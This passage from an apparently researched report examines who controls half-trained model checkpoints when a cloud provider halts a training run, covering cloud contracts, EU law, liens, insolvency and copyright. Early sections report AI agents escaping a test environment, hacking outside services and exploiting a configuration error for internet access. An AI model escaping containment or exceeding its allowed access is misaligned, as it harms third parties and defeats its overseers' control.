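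For the cluster in the worked example, nine minutes would cost about $19,000 and eight hours about $1 million. A large training run might take longer to recover than Railway did, because it needs most of its machines, the network between them and its storage to work at once, while a hosting company can bring its customers back a few at a time. On the other hand, a training run doesn't have millions of users trying to log in. Railway's outage doesn't show how long a halted cluster would take to recover, but it suggests that a provider should be ready to restore the machines and network along with the login.

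### Restarting after OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its own training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July its AI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported. (Containers are packages in which software runs separately from other programs.)

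*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI restarted work after stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then checked each job before letting it resume. On August 18, a significant number of jobs and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run were still waiting. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first.

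OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays", but gave no sum. At the prices in the worked example, two weeks of idle time on 50,000 chips would cost $42 million. It's unclear how close that is to OpenAI's bill, because the size of the affected clusters is unknown and many of the machines may have stayed in use. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and OpenAI later stressed that the pause "did not halt all research". A developer can use its chips for other work when it pauses its own run, but not when it is locked out of its cloud account.

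Some of the cost continued after the restart. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models whenever they use tools during reinforcement learning, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored inference (running the model to produce output). If half of the example cluster's time went on such inference, the monitoring would cost about $300,000 a day. A provider or regulator that allowed a run to resume on similar conditions would make the rest of the run more expensive.

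The September pause began after a research model escaped a restricted training environment on September 20, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, eleven days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It barred internet access when training restarted, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Neither report on the restart gives a cost.

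During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, then fixed the weaknesses they found. It had its own files and staff throughout, so repairs and testing probably took much more of the time than reloading checkpoints. A customer whose provider halts a run over a security problem might need as long for repairs, and couldn't begin most of them until the provider restored its access.

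## What do cloud contracts say about the customer's files?

A provider that halts a training run normally relies on its contract with the customer, so the contract is the first place to look for rules about the checkpoints. Small customers accept the provider's standard terms, while frontier developers negotiate their own contracts, few of which are public. CoreWeave has filed two with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, with some numbers and passages redacted: its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, and its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025.

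This section compares the standard terms of AWS and CoreWeave. The main AWS text used here is the June 1 version of its Customer Agreement (AWS, 2026). There is a newer version dated August 14, but according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, AWS changed only how it determines a customer's country and the formatting of some tables. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) are older but still on its website.

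Standard terms may change during a training run that lasts several months. AWS can revise its agreement by posting a new version, and CoreWeave can do so without notifying customers.

### Who owns the files under the contract

All four contracts leave the weights with the customer. AWS counts "any computational results" customers derive from their own material as customer content. Weights seem to fit that description, since the customer's code computes them from the customer's data. CoreWeave's public terms cover all data the customer creates on its machines, and the two negotiated contracts make the customer the "sole and exclusive owner" of whatever it creates or stores there. These clauses bind only the provider and the customer, not creditors or other outsiders.

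The provider may still have some rights to access the files. AWS may use customer content only to run its services or to comply with the law or a binding order. CoreWeave's public terms are broader, allowing it to "access, read, preserve, and disclose" information if it reasonably believes this is necessary to enforce its terms, deal with a security problem or protect the public, among other reasons. CoreWeave could therefore decide on its own to keep a suspended customer's checkpoint as evidence. OpenAI negotiated much tighter limits, under which CoreWeave may access OpenAI's data only where a law or an official demand requires it, and must give OpenAI written notice first.

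### When a provider may cut off access

AWS can suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that there are grounds such as a security risk to AWS or anyone else, possible legal liability, suspected fraud, a serious breach of the contract, late payment or bankruptcy. The notice may give no warning in practice, because an email counts as received when AWS sends it, even if nobody reads it. Customers also confirm that they aren't on government sanctions lists or the US Entity List. A developer that the government adds to one of these lists would probably be in breach straight away.

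CoreWeave's contract with Meta also lets CoreWeave suspend access at its sole discretion to protect the security of its network. CoreWeave can also suspend access when a government demand requires it, but it must notify Meta as early as the law allows so that Meta can go to court before the suspension starts. If Meta pays late, CoreWeave can end running jobs after written notice.

In its contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave may not suspend service for any reason except those on a short list:

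- a court or law enforcement order that expressly requires it
- a legally binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave
- an outage that both companies have agreed on
- an event outside CoreWeave's control, such as a natural disaster
- undisputed bills that remain unpaid after notice and a period to pay
- a request from OpenAI itself under the security rules

Suspected misuse isn't among the listed grounds on which CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI's service. Even when CoreWeave has valid grounds, it must immediately tell OpenAI the cause if the law permits, help OpenAI challenge a law enforcement or court order, and use its best efforts to restore service. OpenAI doesn't have to pay for the lost service unless its own breach was the sole cause of the order or regulatory demand. AWS may choose whether to bill customers during a suspension, and they must pay any fees it bills. CoreWeave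 therefore has a stronger financial reason than AWS to end a suspension quickly.

Google Cloud removed insolvency as a reason for termination in October 2025, according to its published list of changes. But in September 2026 ConductAtlas detected new wording that lets Google suspend customers who pay in arrears if it reasonably determines that they might not pay. A developer with shaky finances could then lose access before missing a payment. Google can also suspend or terminate services for breaching its acceptable use policy. It isn't clear which clause Google relied on when it suspended Railway.

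| | AWS, standard terms | CoreWeave, public terms | CoreWeave and Meta | CoreWeave and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main grounds for suspension | Security risk, possible liability, suspected fraud, serious breach, late payment, insolvency | Non-payment, invalid payment details, serious breach | Emergency maintenance, network security, government demands, non-payment | Legal orders, binding regulatory demands, agreed outages, events outside CoreWeave's control, undisputed unpaid bills |
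| Notice | Effective as soon as AWS sends an email | Written notice before blocking API access over late payment | Early notice of government demands where lawful; written notice of late payment | Immediate notice of the cause where lawful; time to pay overdue bills |
| Access to files during suspension | No stated right | No stated right | No stated right | No stated right, but CoreWeave must work to restore service |
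| Retention after termination | 30 days, unless AWS terminates for cause or at a government's request | No minimum; up to 30 days before CoreWeave acts on a deletion request | No minimum; length of the recovery period redacted | Service continues for a transition period of redacted length |
| Conditions for retrieval | Customer has paid everything due | Customer must export before the contract ends | Customer must export before the contract ends | Customer pays for the transition period; conditions after non-payment redacted |
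| Liability | Nothing for the value of content; cap of 12 months' fees | Cap of 12 months' fees | Cap redacted; no lost profits | Cap redacted; doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

### Files during a suspension

None of the four contracts gives a suspended customer the right to download its files. AWS's clause on the effects of suspension only keeps the customer liable for fees and bars it from claiming the credits AWS gives for poor service. The clause doesn't require AWS to keep the files or give the customer access to them, and it doesn't allow AWS to delete them.

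The rest of the contract continues during a suspension, so AWS must still take reasonable measures to help protect the customer's content against "accidental or unlawful loss". If AWS deliberately deleted a checkpoint during the suspension, the customer could argue that AWS had broken this promise. The customer would have a harder time arguing that AWS must give it access to its content.

AWS may suspend "any portion or all" of its services, so it could cut off access to the chips and leave the storage open. That would often be enough when the problem is an attack from the customer's machines or an unpaid computing bill. The agreement does not require AWS to limit a suspension in this way.

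OpenAI also has no special right to its files during a suspension, despite its stronger contract. Its negotiators apparently concentrated on making suspensions rare and short. This protects OpenAI well against an overcautious provider, but less well against a court order that shuts down a cluster for months. OpenAI's access would then depend largely on how the court worded the order.

### Files after the contract ends

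Under AWS's standard terms, a suspension can quickly become a termination. AWS can end the contract if the customer hasn't fixed the problem within 30 days, or immediately if the problem can't be fixed. It can also terminate immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". This is a surprisingly weak condition, since AWS may disclose customer content to a government only under a legal requirement or a binding order.

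The time a customer has to copy its checkpoints depends on why the contract ends. If AWS ends it without giving a reason, it must give at least 30 days' notice and then leave the files in place for another 30 days, so the customer has at least 60 days in all. If AWS ends it because of a breach, an unresolved suspension or a government request, it doesn't promise to keep the files for 30 days after termination.

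Suppose AWS suspends a developer on March 1 over a suspected attack. The developer can't download its files while suspended. If it can't prove its innocence by March 31, AWS may terminate the contract, and from the day it does, this clause doesn't require it to keep the files. AWS might well choose to keep them longer or agree to return them.

Even a customer with the full 30 days can retrieve its files only after paying AWS everything it owes, without deducting any claims it has against AWS. A developer that owed one month's rent for the cluster in the earlier cost example would have to pay $90 million before AWS had to release the checkpoint. This gives AWS a strong bargaining position, particularly against a company that needs the model to raise more money.

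The agreement also sets no deadline for AWS to delete the files. After the 30 days, AWS may remove them but doesn't have to, so a customer can't tell from the agreement how long a copy of its weights will remain.

Under CoreWeave's public terms, a customer can instruct CoreWeave to delete its data when a contract ends. CoreWeave does so after a recovery period of up to 30 days, and within 180 days overall. Because the terms set no minimum recovery period, CoreWeave could offer one day and still comply. The terms also set no timetable for deletion if the customer gives no instruction, perhaps because it has gone bankrupt. CoreWeave can also delete an account for non-payment, and the terms don't specify a period for the customer to retrieve its data first.

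Meta's contract follows the same pattern, but the length of the recovery period is redacted. Before the term ends, Meta must export whatever it wants to keep. If Meta fails to correct a serious breach in time, CoreWeave can sell the servers or prepare them for another customer. Meta would still owe all remaining fees, less whatever CoreWeave earned from the servers. CoreWeave must securely delete Meta's data once it no longer needs the data to provide the service. This protects Meta against theft but could destroy the last copy.

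Under OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave, if either company ends the contract for any reason, CoreWeave must generally keep providing the service for a transition period. It must give at least two weeks' written notice of the period's end date. OpenAI pays for the service as before and can use the time to copy its checkpoints or perhaps finish a run. Afterwards, CoreWeave must remove OpenAI's technology and confidential information from the servers before passing the servers on. If the contract was ended for non-payment, CoreWeave has to provide the transition period only under certain conditions, which it redacted from the public copy.

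The same contract requires CoreWeave to follow a "zero retention policy" for OpenAI's data, subject to the law. The published text doesn't define this policy, but it presumably means CoreWeave keeps no copies once OpenAI has finished with the machines. CoreWeave must also preserve records and other evidence after a security incident. The two duties could conflict if a security incident led to a halt in training and the checkpoint was evidence.

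Microsoft's standard data-protection terms have for years required it to keep a customer's data in a limited-function account for 90 days after a subscription ends, three times as long as AWS's period. A developer would have to check whether the 90-day period still applies and whether it covers an account that Microsoft closed for a breach of contract.

### What a customer can claim for lost weights

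AWS customers can expect little compensation if they lose a model. AWS excludes liability for "the value of your content", lost profits and periods when its services are unavailable. In the earlier example, repeating 60 days of training would cost $180 million. AWS would very likely argue that this is the value of the lost content and therefore excluded.

AWS also caps any remaining liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the "services that gave rise to the liability". The size of the cap could depend on which services an arbitrator counts. It would be $3,864 if the arbitrator counted only a year's storage fees for one 14 TB checkpoint, but $180 million if the arbitrator counted 60 days of rent for the cluster. The cap matters only if the customer can first get around the exclusion for lost content.

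The customer may therefore do better demanding the files than seeking damages. Customers that contract with AWS's main US company must generally use arbitration, a private alternative to the courts. An arbitrator can order AWS to act as well as award money. But the customer must first send AWS a letter describing the dispute, then start the proceedings and persuade the arbitrator to issue an order, which may be difficult to finish in 30 days.

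OpenAI is also in a stronger position than Meta to recover losses. The liability cap and the exclusion of indirect losses in its contract do not apply if CoreWeave acts with gross negligence or wilful misconduct. CoreWeave could therefore face a very large claim if it deliberately locked OpenAI out without a valid ground. Meta's contract excludes lost profits and business interruption, and its published text has no similar exception.

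### Does the EU Data Act help a suspended customer?

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, gives cloud customers in the EU a right to switch providers or move their data to their own machines. Under Article 25, the contract can't require more than two months' notice. The provider then has 30 days to help complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that moving within 30 days is technically unfeasible. After that, the customer must have at least another 30 days to retrieve its data, and then the provider must erase it.

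The right covers data that the customer puts in or generates by using the service, which should include checkpoints. From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge switching fees, including transfer fees. They may still charge a penalty for ending a contract early.

CoreWeave's *Data Act Addendum* (2025) shows how a provider can limit the practical value of these rights. European customers can leave on two months' notice but still owe every fee for the full term. A developer with two years left on a large cluster would have to pay for both, so it would rarely want to leave. The customer must also export or delete its data before the contract ends, which seems hard to reconcile with the 30 days the Act allows for retrieval afterwards. CoreWeave excludes services that it has customised for a customer, and a frontier cluster could easily count as one. This exclusion may be wider than the law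 allows, because the Act exempts custom-built services from only some of its switching rules.

The Act doesn't expressly settle whether a customer that the provider has suspended for cause can still use the right to switch to retrieve its files. The customer could give notice that it wants to switch and argue that the minimum retrieval period has no exception for breaches or unpaid bills. The provider could reply that it only has to continue the services due under the contract, and that the contract allows a suspension. If a court order or sanctions caused the suspension, the provider would have a stronger argument, because the right to switch doesn't cancel other laws. Even a customer that won might wait three months, two for notice and one for the move.

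If the provider has already terminated the contract, the customer may no longer have a service to switch from. It could instead rely on Article 13, which covers unfair terms that one business imposes on another and presumes a term unfair if it prevents a business from getting a copy of its data within a reasonable time after termination. AWS's refusal to promise any retrieval period after a termination for cause might be challenged on this basis. But Article 13 only protects customers that couldn't influence the term, and a frontier developer that negotiated its own contract would struggle to show that it couldn't.

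Article 13 also rules out imposed terms that exclude liability for gross negligence or intentional acts in connection with data. This is probably why AWS changed its agreement on September 9, 2025, three days before the Act began to apply. According to AWS's *What's Changed*, it revised its liability terms to refer to legal limits, and for EU customers it no longer excludes or caps liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. An EU developer whose checkpoints AWS recklessly deleted would have a better claim than an American one. The Act therefore seems more likely to help customers get compensation for lost files than urgent access to their files during a suspension.

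### Can a provider stop a run on safety grounds?

A safety clause like the one Musk has claimed for SpaceX would be unusual. None of the four contracts here lists the danger of a customer's AI model as a ground for suspension, but some of the standard grounds may be broad enough to cover it. AWS can act if a customer's use of its services "poses a security risk" to any third party. It might argue that training a model with strong hacking abilities meets this test, though that would be difficult to argue while the model is still in training and has no outside users.

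By contrast, OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave doesn't let CoreWeave terminate if OpenAI uses the machines unlawfully or breaks CoreWeave's acceptable use policy. CoreWeave's only remedy is to have OpenAI cover the cost of claims that third parties bring against CoreWeave. Misuse isn't a ground for suspension either, so CoreWeave couldn't stop a run just because it believed the model was dangerous, even if it had good evidence.

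A customer has sensible reasons to want this clause. It is spending enormous sums on the run, and its provider may know little about AI safety or may have a commercial interest in stopping the run. But the clause would also limit the enforcement role that Heim and colleagues propose for providers. Before CoreWeave could pause an OpenAI run at a regulator's request, the regulator would need either a legally binding demand and authority over CoreWeave, or a court or law enforcement order that expressly required the suspension. Any such demand or order would also have to cover access to the checkpoints while the run is stopped, because the contract doesn't.

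## Who can claim a half-trained model?

The ownership clauses in cloud contracts don't settle the claims of lenders, copyright owners and other outsiders. Those claims depend on the general law, which differs between countries and has rarely dealt with model weights.

### The disk, the rights and the copy

One company can own a disk while another holds the rights in the files on it. Under CoreWeave's contract with Meta, CoreWeave owns all the hardware, including servers it reserves for Meta, and Meta owns the files. CoreWeave has a licence to store and copy those files, but only to provide the service and only while the contract lasts. After the contract ends, CoreWeave may still have Meta's files on its disks but no licence to use them.

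A party can hold the rights in a file without being able to demand a copy. An AWS customer that owes money keeps its rights in the weights but may have to pay before it can download them. A research partner might be entitled by contract to receive every checkpoint without owning any of them. Someone who claims "the model" may therefore want a copy of the files, control over who uses them, or money from their sale.

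### How the law protects weights

Trade secret law probably protects unreleased weights best. In the US, the UK and the EU, it broadly covers information that is valuable because others don't have it, if the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights on a provider's disks can still qualify if the provider must keep them confidential. CoreWeave's contract with Meta treats the stored files as confidential information and requires encryption, which should help Meta show that it took reasonable steps.

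Trade secret law mainly lets the holder act against people who improperly obtain, use or disclose the secret. The developer therefore has a good argument against a provider that runs or sells the developer's weights, but a weaker one against a provider that leaves them untouched and refuses to hand them over.

A copyright claim is less certain. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US Copyright Office refuses to register works generated purely by AI, and that the Supreme Court left this position in place in March 2026 when it declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Weights differ from the pictures or text a model produces, but they raise a similar difficulty because an algorithm sets each number. A developer could reply that its staff chose the design, the data and the training settings. It has a much easier case for the training code, which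 copyright protects like other software if people wrote it.

Property law would give the developer rights against outsiders as well as against its provider. English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: "things in possession", which are physical objects, and "things in action", which are rights such as debts. The *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, in force since December 2, 2025, allows something to be property even if it fits neither category. The Act doesn't list which digital things qualify. The Law Commission, which drafted the original bill, wrote in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* that it intended the new category for crypto-tokens "and potentially other assets".

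Weights may not be among those other assets. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2026), lists the features that English law has traditionally looked for in property, including exclusive control and rivalrousness, which means that one person's use of a thing prevents another's. Crypto-tokens pass the rivalrousness test because someone who transfers a token no longer has it. A checkpoint passes less easily because the provider and the developer can each hold an identical copy and run it at the same time. Encrypting the files gives the developer exclusive control of the key, but anyone who obtains the key and a copy can also use the model.

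If weights are only information, contracts that assign ownership of them may achieve less than they seem to. The Society for Computers & Law's *Information is Still Not Property* warns lawyers against the "meaningless" statement that the results of a project belong to its sponsor. That criticism is probably too harsh for the CoreWeave contracts, since a clause making Meta the owner at least stops CoreWeave from claiming the files. But the clause may not give Meta any rights to enforce against a stranger who obtains a copy.

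None of these laws requires the model to be finished. Copyright can protect a draft, and trade secret law can protect experiments, including failed ones. Being unfinished affects the weights' value more than their legal status. A buyer who wants to continue the run also needs the training code and probably the data, and the developer may not hold transferable rights in all of them.

### Can a provider hold files as a garage holds a car?

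A cloud provider with unpaid invoices would like the right to keep a checkpoint until the customer pays, as a garage can usually keep a car it has repaired. This right, called a possessory lien, puts the garage in a strong position even if the owner is insolvent, because nobody can take the car without settling the bill.

The Court of Appeal in England rejected a claim to a lien over a database in *Your Response v Datateam* in March 2014. Datateam, a magazine publisher, had hired Your Response to maintain its subscriber database. When the two fell out over the contract, Your Response claimed the lien for its unpaid fees. The IP Whiteboard article *Possessory liens over IP or data* (2014) likens their contract to one for cloud services, so the case is a fairly close match for a dispute over model weights left with a cloud provider.

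The judges held that a company can control electronic information but can't possess it, as Pinsent Masons reported. The company Your Response had practical control of the database, but storing information on a physical device didn't make the information a physical object. The court accepted that there was a powerful case for changing the law, according to Mondaq's *Intangible property, such as electronic databases, may not be subject to liens*, but left that to Parliament.

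The 2025 Act doesn't appear to make that change. It allows a digital thing to be property without providing that anyone can possess it or hold it under a lien. A cloud provider also may not have done the kind of work that a lien requires. According to Olswang's *Tangible vs intangible*, the lien belongs to someone who lawfully holds another person's property in order to do work on it. Your Response updated the database, whereas a provider that rents out chips leaves the training to the customer's own software.

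The ruling also weakens the developer's position. English law lets owners sue for conversion when someone wrongly keeps or disposes of their goods. But according to the summary in Inner Temple Library's *Your Response Ltd v Datateam Business Media Ltd* (2014), the court refused the lien because there was nothing that could be possessed, stolen or converted. If a provider wrongly kept an English developer's weights, the developer would therefore probably have to rely on the contract and the law of confidence.

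American law varies by state, and some courts have allowed conversion claims over electronic records. This could matter to Meta, whose contract with CoreWeave falls under New York law. If a court treats files like goods when a customer wants them back, a provider might argue that it may also hold them like goods until the customer pays. The court wouldn't have to agree, because separate rules govern liens.

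According to Mondaq's *Holding Data Hostage*, the English ruling means that suppliers can withhold data until they are paid only if the contract gives them that right. AWS requires customers to pay before retrieving their files after termination, which has much the same effect as a lien. The payment and termination clauses in CoreWeave's contract with Meta contain no such condition.

A provider may gain by withholding files even when it has no right to. Gowling WLG's *I want my data back* notes that outgoing suppliers often do this to get disputed bills paid. The customer can go to court, but if its cluster costs millions of dollars a day, it may prefer to pay first and argue afterwards. This tactic only works if the provider has the only usable copy, and a developer may well have last night's checkpoint stored elsewhere.

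### Lenders and administrators

Lenders commonly take security over a developer's assets. If the developer defaults, the lender can have those assets sold and keep the proceeds, up to the amount of the loan, ahead of ordinary creditors. The lender usually has to register its security to enforce it against third parties.

American law lets lenders take security over a very broad class of intangible assets, which probably includes weights. An English lender may have weaker protection if a court regards the weights as mere information. Its security could still cover the copyright in the training code and the developer's contractual rights against the provider. The contractual rights might be nearly as valuable as the weights, because they include whatever right the developer has to demand a copy. But security doesn't give a lender a login or an encryption key, so the lender will need help from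 the provider or the developer's staff to get the weights.

When a developer becomes insolvent, an administrator often takes charge of its assets on behalf of all the creditors, though in American reorganisations the company's own managers often stay in charge. The law usually pauses debt collection by individual creditors, so neither the lender nor the provider can simply take the model.

An insolvent developer's administrator generally gets no better rights against the provider than the developer had. If the developer had to pay its bills before downloading the checkpoint, the provider will argue that the administrator must too. The administrator could reply that this would let one ordinary creditor be paid ahead of the others. The outcome is hard to predict and may depend on the country and on whether the provider ended the contract before the insolvency began.

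CoreWeave can end its contract with Meta if Meta becomes the subject of a bankruptcy petition. Insolvency law in both the US and the UK restricts such clauses, partly because a supplier that ends its contract can destroy the business that creditors hope to sell. The restrictions have exceptions, so an administrator would be unwise to assume that the checkpoints are safe. Storing them would cost little, but the rent already owed to the provider is a much bigger problem.

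If the provider is insolvent, its creditors can claim the disks because the provider owns them. That shouldn't give the creditors any right to use the customer's weights, but someone still has to remove the files or wipe the disks before selling the hardware.

### Partners who supplied data or a base model

A developer may start from another company's model and train it further. The half-trained weights are then a modified version of that company's weights, and its licence may limit who can use them. The company may not be entitled to a copy of the new checkpoint, but it can still block a sale if the licence doesn't pass to the buyer. An administrator who advertises the weights without reading the licence could be offering weights that no buyer may lawfully run.

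A partner that supplied confidential data has a similar claim. Its contract may require the developer to return or destroy the data when the project ends. That is simple for the original files, but if the contract doesn't mention models trained on the data, the two sides can disagree about whether it covers the weights. The developer will describe the weights as something new that it made with the data, while the supplier will try to show that they still contain parts of its data, as copyright owners have been trying to do in court.

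### Do weights contain copies of other people's works?

Courts in England and Germany reached different conclusions on this question one week apart in November 2025. In the English case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself. Stability had argued that the training took place outside the UK on Amazon's computers, according to Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*.

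Getty then argued that the weights were an "infringing copy" of its pictures. British law prohibits importing, possessing, selling or distributing such a copy without permission if the person knows, or has reason to believe, that it infringes. According to Wiggin (2025), the judge, Joanna Smith, agreed that a purely electronic file could be an infringing copy. But she decided that these weights weren't one, because they had never stored Getty's pictures, even though Stability had copied the pictures to train the model.

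Her view of electronic files could matter to anyone left holding weights from a halted run. If a model did contain copies of copyrighted works, a provider that kept it after a warning from the copyright owner might also be infringing, and so might an administrator who sold it.

The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, the Munich regional court held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics, and that this counted as copying even though the models stored them only as probability values. GEMA didn't have to identify which weights held a song, because it was enough that simple requests produced recognisable lyrics, as Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* explains.

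The same court ruled against Suno, an American AI music company, on July 31, 2026. According to the court's press release, republished in DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO*, GEMA gave Suno's system the lyrics, title and style of six well-known songs, without specifying the melody, harmony or rhythm. The system produced music so close to the originals that the court ruled out chance. The court concluded that two versions of the model contained the songs, and that storing those versions on servers in Germany infringed copyright there.

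The conflict between the Suno ruling and the Getty judgment is probably narrower than the direct contradiction The Freelance describes in *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Both sides in Getty's case agreed that the weights stored no visual information from the training pictures, as Paul, Weiss point out in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, whereas the Munich court found as a fact that the models had memorised the songs. An English judge might also find a copy in a model that could reproduce a whole song.

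None of the three cases is over. Getty's appeal was pending on November 23, 2026, when Legal 500 published *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026). OpenAI has appealed and says its models learn statistical relationships and don't store copies, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). The Suno ruling wasn't final when the court announced it.

An early checkpoint may contain less of a song than a later one, because models tend to memorise material they see many times. A copyright owner would have to show what the particular checkpoint contains. GEMA was able to do this by entering prompts into products already on the market, but outsiders cannot prompt an unreleased checkpoint on a blocked account.

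Which country's law applies can also depend on whether anyone has used the model. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court decided that it could hear the news agency ANI's claim against OpenAI even though the servers were abroad. One of its reasons, according to Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026), was that ChatGPT had produced the disputed answers in India for Indian users. The public has usually not used a half-trained model, so the location of the machines may matter more.

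In the US, the main dispute has been whether training is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a trial judge ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that building a library from pirated ones was not, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026). On that reasoning, a copyright owner might have a better claim against the training data in a suspended account than against the weights stored there.

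The same article covers Thomson Reuters's case against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on material derived from Thomson Reuters's summaries of court decisions. A federal appeals court ruled against ROSS in 2026, six years after the case began, although ROSS no longer operates. The case shows that a copyright claim over a model can continue after its developer stops operating, but the ruling doesn't settle the law for models that generate text.

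People whose personal data went into the training may also have claims. EU data protection law lets them ask for their data to be erased in some circumstances. This right is easy to apply to a training file that contains their names and addresses. To apply it to the weights, they would have to show that the model holds information about them that someone could extract, which is much the same factual dispute as the one over the songs. Such a claim would concern erasure or use of the data, and perhaps compensation, but wouldn't entitle anyone to a copy of the model.

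### An insolvent developer with three claimants

Suppose a developer goes bankrupt during a training run. It owes its cloud provider $90 million, which is one month's rent for the cluster in the earlier cost example, and owes $150 million to a lender with security over all its assets. A music publisher says the model has memorised its songs and asks a court to order the model destroyed. The administrator finds a buyer willing to pay $100 million for the latest checkpoint and the training code.

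| | What they want | Kind of claim | Where the law is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | $90 million, with the files as leverage | Money; possession only if the contract allows it to withhold the files | Whether a right to withhold works against the administrator and the lender |
| Lender | The proceeds of a sale | Money | Whether its security covers the weights themselves |
| Administrator | A copy to sell | Possession | Whether it must pay the old bills first |
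| Music publisher | Destruction, or else damages | Use and money | Whether the weights contain copies, and whether destruction would be proportionate |

If the provider has no right to withhold the files, the lender receives the whole $100 million, ignoring the administrator's costs. The provider becomes an ordinary creditor and may get little or nothing. If the provider has that right, and it binds everyone else, somebody has to pay it $90 million to release the checkpoint, which leaves the lender with $10 million.

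A recent backup outside the provider's cloud would give the administrator a copy to sell, so lenders might reasonably require regular backups as a condition of the loan.

If the court awards the publisher damages for past copying, the publisher would normally become another ordinary creditor, behind the lender. If the court orders the model destroyed, there would be nothing left to sell. Even the possibility of a destruction order lowers the price. A buyer who sees a 30% chance of losing the model might offer $70 million at most. That is less than the provider's $90 million bill, so nobody would pay the bill in full to release the checkpoint. The provider would have to accept less or keep files that it has no right to use.

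The publisher can have this effect without owning the weights or being able to obtain a copy. Its claim might also survive the sale. A buyer that moved the checkpoint to servers in Germany would be making a new copy there, which could infringe copyright under the Munich rulings if the weights do contain the songs.

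## Should checkpoints be preserved as evidence?

The music publisher in the last example would lose its best evidence if the provider deleted the weights. A regulator investigating an unlicensed run could have the same problem. Still, a checkpoint is worth keeping only if it could settle a question that cheaper records can't.

### What a checkpoint could prove

An investigator who can read the weights can test what the model could do when training stopped. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system for checking whether developers follow rules on large training runs. Under it, inspectors could check a model's benchmark scores and train the model further on a particular task to bring out its abilities. A poor score from a half-trained model wouldn't show that the finished model would have been harmless.

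A checkpoint can also help show where a model came from. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) points out that two honest runs of the same procedure never end with the same weights. If a developer's early checkpoint closely matches another company's model, the match is very unlikely to be chance. Further training moves the weights away from their starting point, so an early checkpoint would usually be better evidence than a late one.

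It is much harder to tell from a single checkpoint how the developer trained the model. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tampered with the training of an image classifier so that it would mislabel ten chosen pictures. All ten attacks worked, but the model's overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%. An investigator with only the final weights and a standard test would probably not have noticed the tampering.

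Logs are better evidence than checkpoints of who did what. They can show which account started a run, how many chips the run used and where the account sent files. According to Heim and colleagues, billing records and basic technical data would probably also show whether a job was training and how much computing it took, but not what type of data the developer used or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

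Logs should be enough to settle a dispute over a bill or the size of a run. Investigators would also want the logs first after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, to see which commands the agents ran and which machines they reached. The weights could help later, to test whether the same model would do it again. Logs are also far smaller than checkpoints, and a thief can't run them as a model. A provider should keep the logs after almost any disputed halt, and keep checkpoints when the dispute is about what the model contains, what it can do or how the developer trained it.

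### Re-running parts of the training

Shavit adapts an earlier method, proof of learning, to check how a developer trained a model. The inspector repeats only a few short stretches of the run, because repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original.

His scheme relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different hash. At random moments during training, each chip would save the part of the model in its memory and record a hash of it. The developer would keep a training transcript, made up of the data in the order the model saw it, the training settings and a series of checkpoints, including any optimizer state. An inspection would then go roughly like this:

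1. The developer gives the inspector hashes of the transcript, so it can't change the transcript later without the inspector noticing.
2. The inspector picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, say those from steps 40,000 and 41,000.
3. On a computer that both sides trust, the inspector loads the first checkpoint of a pair and trains it for 1,000 steps on the data listed in the transcript.
4. The inspector compares the result with the second checkpoint.
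5. The inspector also checks that the transcript leads to the weights whose hashes the chips recorded.

The two results in step 4 won't match exactly, because GPUs round numbers and may add them up in a different order each time. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore divide the gap between the two results by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If W₁ and W₂ are the saved checkpoints and Ŵ is the inspector's result, the error is:

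distance(Ŵ, W₂) ÷ average of distance(Ŵ, W₁) and distance(W₂, W₁)

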